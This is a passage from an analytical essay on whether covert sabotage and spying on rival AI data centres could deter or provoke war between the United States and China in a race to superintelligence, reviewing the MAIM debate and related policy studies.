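A state could also claim to have access to a rival's systems without using it or even having it. Delaney suggests that China might claim, truthfully or not, to have put malicious code into American training runs, and that the United States might then distrust its own models for sensitive uses. A state that is bluffing has no access to lose, so its rival has reason to doubt any such claim. If the claim is true, it could prompt the rival to inspect its systems and end the access.

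### Would the rival believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the MAIM proposal within days in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that the threat was not believable because, as Mazarr later summarised it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone, since a state would lose about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival destroy it. They added that because nobody would know when the critical moment had come, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

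Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even against a state determined to race. It might steer that state away from the riskiest methods, and protecting a project takes money that could have gone into research. If the state protects its project anyway and refuses to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

The point about cost is sensible, but the inference about intentions is dangerous. Companies have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as keeping out criminals and competitors. Cisco changed how it shipped equipment after learning that the NSA had intercepted its routers, and any developer that found an implant in its cluster would surely do something similar. A spying government that treated this as proof of aggression would be blaming the developer for reacting to the government's own implant.

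In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. They say nuclear deterrence works because everyone can recognise an attack, see it coming and tell who launched it. They add that the victim's weapons would survive and the victim would almost certainly retaliate, that the weapons stay under human control, and that both sides understand all this. They argue that AI sabotage clearly lacks several of these features and may lack the rest.

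Hendrycks and Khoja call the comparison unhelpful, since MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliation. That answers the points about retaliating and identifying the culprit, but a state still has to see the project and decide when it has become intolerable. They argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested where that line lies. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a government could cross a vague line in AI development without anyone outside the laboratory knowing.

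Wildeford and Delaney also warn that fear of retaliation could deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might choose to risk American dominance in AI rather than sabotage an American project. The argument that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation doesn't answer this, because here the victim of the sabotage would be retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja reply more convincingly that attitudes would change as governments grasped the danger, and that a state might then accept sabotage as self-defence. Leaders would need to accept this before a crisis, because during one few would be inclined to excuse an attack on their own country.

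Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later estimated the probability of each step in the argument. The estimates were a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use sabotage or force to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying them gives about a 25 per cent chance of all three. These are one person's guesses, and the result assumes they are largely independent, but the first two both depend on China's ability to follow American progress. If China lost its access, it might neither notice the danger nor know when to act.

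### Striking before the access is gone

A state that fears losing its access has a reason to use it early, as Israel did with Hezbollah's pagers in September 2024. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) argues that this pressure grows in an acute crisis, because cyberattacks work best as a surprise and a government that thinks war is likely anyway is tempted to use them first. A related essay in War on the Rocks says early use is the kind of surprise that matters most for stability.

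In an AI race, both governments could be under this pressure at once. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each government expects the other to attack if it thinks its rival is close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. Compromised hardware would add another deadline, because the owner of an implant might expect the rival to inspect its own clusters as tension rose, just as the rival was starting its most important training run.

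Using secret access early doesn't have to mean going to war. If a state expects to lose its access anyway, it gives up little intelligence by carrying out limited sabotage. But the victim can't tell whether the attack is limited or whether similar implants are about to disable its military networks. The usual doubt about what an implant is for would be most dangerous at that point.

### The argument for leaving data centres exposed

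If spying and covert sabotage help states avoid open attacks, very good security could be dangerous, because a state that can't secretly enter a rival's cluster may have no option but missiles. Delaney's list of policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour therefore includes not pursuing "cybersecurity level 5", the highest of five levels in RAND's scheme for protecting AI models. It also includes building data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people.

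Hendrycks and Khoja likewise want states to avoid protecting AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If so, a state that exposed its secret access to a rival's hardware could increase the danger even if the rival never retaliated, because losing that access would leave the state with fewer alternatives to war.

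A reply defending MAIM, posted below Wildeford and Delaney's article, calls stealing a model arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states without damaging anything. A state that could keep copying its rival's newest models would have less reason to fear being left behind, so theft can itself reduce the danger. Arnold thinks such theft is likely to cause escalation, because spying to monitor a rival's progress looks much like spying to win the race.

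The argument for weak security has serious problems. Criminals and terrorists could use the same weaknesses that let in responsible foreign governments, and a thief who took a dangerous model would make everyone less safe. Companies would also have to leave valuable property exposed for the benefit of a foreign intelligence service. If it is worth letting rivals see each other's work, agreed inspections are a better way to do it, because the owner can decide who inspects and what they see.

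The other side recommends more protection, because a state has less reason to attack a rival's project that it cannot destroy. Mazarr proposes that states promise not to attack each other, and that they hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure so that no first strike could succeed. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

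But Mazarr also wants the United States to know as much as possible about China's AI programme. If China followed the same advice and hid its clusters, American intelligence would see less. Dispersal and spare capacity obstruct intelligence less than concealment does, because a government can let outsiders count its data centres and still have too many for them to destroy.

### Accept, bargain or attack

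Once a state has lost its covert means and can't soon replace them, it can accept the rival's progress, bargain over it or use force.

The case for acceptance is that the rival may never gain the power to dominate. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, which still has its nuclear deterrent. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* finds that the military advantages of human-level AI are easy to overstate, because enemies adapt and even a perfect intelligence would struggle to defeat a great power quickly. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly, through many small steps, with no single moment at which a rival takes over.

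A blind state would find this hard to act on, because it might accept the general argument and still worry that its rival was the exception. Satellites and published models would help it follow gradual progress but not detect a secret breakthrough, the case in which acceptance would be a mistake. A state that chose acceptance could still harden its nuclear forces and speed up its own AI work, which might alarm the rival.

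*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the bargain that the leading state could offer. The United States, for example, could promise never to threaten the survival of other countries, even if its AI made this easy. The promise would be hard to believe. A penalty for breaking it that looks large today might mean little to a state that had gained overwhelming power, and American voters might not punish a leader who broke a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. A later president might also have different aims.

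Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the adversary is uncertain. It may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would use it for conquest. A modest promise might then be enough to keep the adversary from starting a war. This complicates the case for spying, because evidence that the United States was close to success would remove some of the doubt that made a bargain possible, though evidence of only ordinary progress would make a bargain easier.

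Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would accept a halt only if they could detect and stop cheating. They propose verifying where chips are and inspecting data centres with the help of AI, and they see the threat of sabotage as an incentive to accept both measures. Secret access could show whether a cluster the rival had declared idle was training a model. But a government that publicly accused the rival of cheating might reveal its source, as Reagan did when he accused Libya. If the rival found the implant first, it might abandon the agreement.

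The remaining choice is force. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, shows how retaliation restrains a nuclear first strike. If π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, a first strike pays only when the prize exceeds

[cost of the strike + (1 − π) × damage from retaliation] / π

With a cost of 5 and possible damage of 100, the prize must exceed 950 if π is 10 per cent, but only about 17 if π is 90 per cent. Under the model's assumptions, this restraint disappears in a race to human-level AI, because the winner would dominate the loser so completely that the loser could not hit back.

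An attack on a rival's data centres before the AI race was won would still face ordinary retaliation, because it would leave the rival's nuclear weapons untouched. But if the attacker believed the model, it would expect to be helpless after the rival's breakthrough, so it would want to attack before then. Without secret access to the rival's hardware, it would have to guess how much time it had.

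Researchers disagree about how likely governments are to reason this way. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues among those who consider preventive conflict most likely, and RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* among the studies that find it least likely. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

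### How covert sabotage might prevent a war

The best argument for covert sabotage is that it gives a frightened government an alternative to bombing. Stuxnet served this purpose for Israel, which might otherwise have bombed Natanz. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed 150 people. He allowed a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with violence.

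Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy and deniability can create "breathing room" in a crisis. If only the victim's leaders know about an attack, they can ignore it without looking weak. The attacker can also stop without publicly backing down. Like Lindsay, Lonergan expects the value of intelligence collection to restrain leaders.

Public opinion may also limit escalation. According to *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were far more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects.

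This evidence may apply only partly to a race for superintelligence. *The Escalation Inversion* itself concludes that cyberattacks relieve pressure in relative peace, or when both sides strongly want to limit a conflict, but may increase it in an acute crisis. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?*, warned policymakers against relying on cyber operations to defuse a crisis, because nobody had experience of them in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. Iran could absorb a cyberattack in 2019 without fearing for its survival, but a government that believed its AI project would decide its future might not ignore the loss of a training run.

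How easily the two governments can avoid escalation also depends on the saboteur's aim. If it only wants to gain time, both governments can keep quiet and the saboteur may keep its access. If it wants the rival to abandon the project, it has to make a demand, and the rival's leaders can no longer treat the damage as an accident.

Continued spying has a similar calming effect only when the findings are reassuring. In the crisis example above, the access prevented an attack 58 per cent of the time, nearly always because the rival was in fact not close to succeeding. But the access could also start a war by showing accurately that the rival was about to succeed. A rival that was not racing would therefore benefit if the spy kept watching. It could hardly say so, though, and its security staff would still remove any implant they found.
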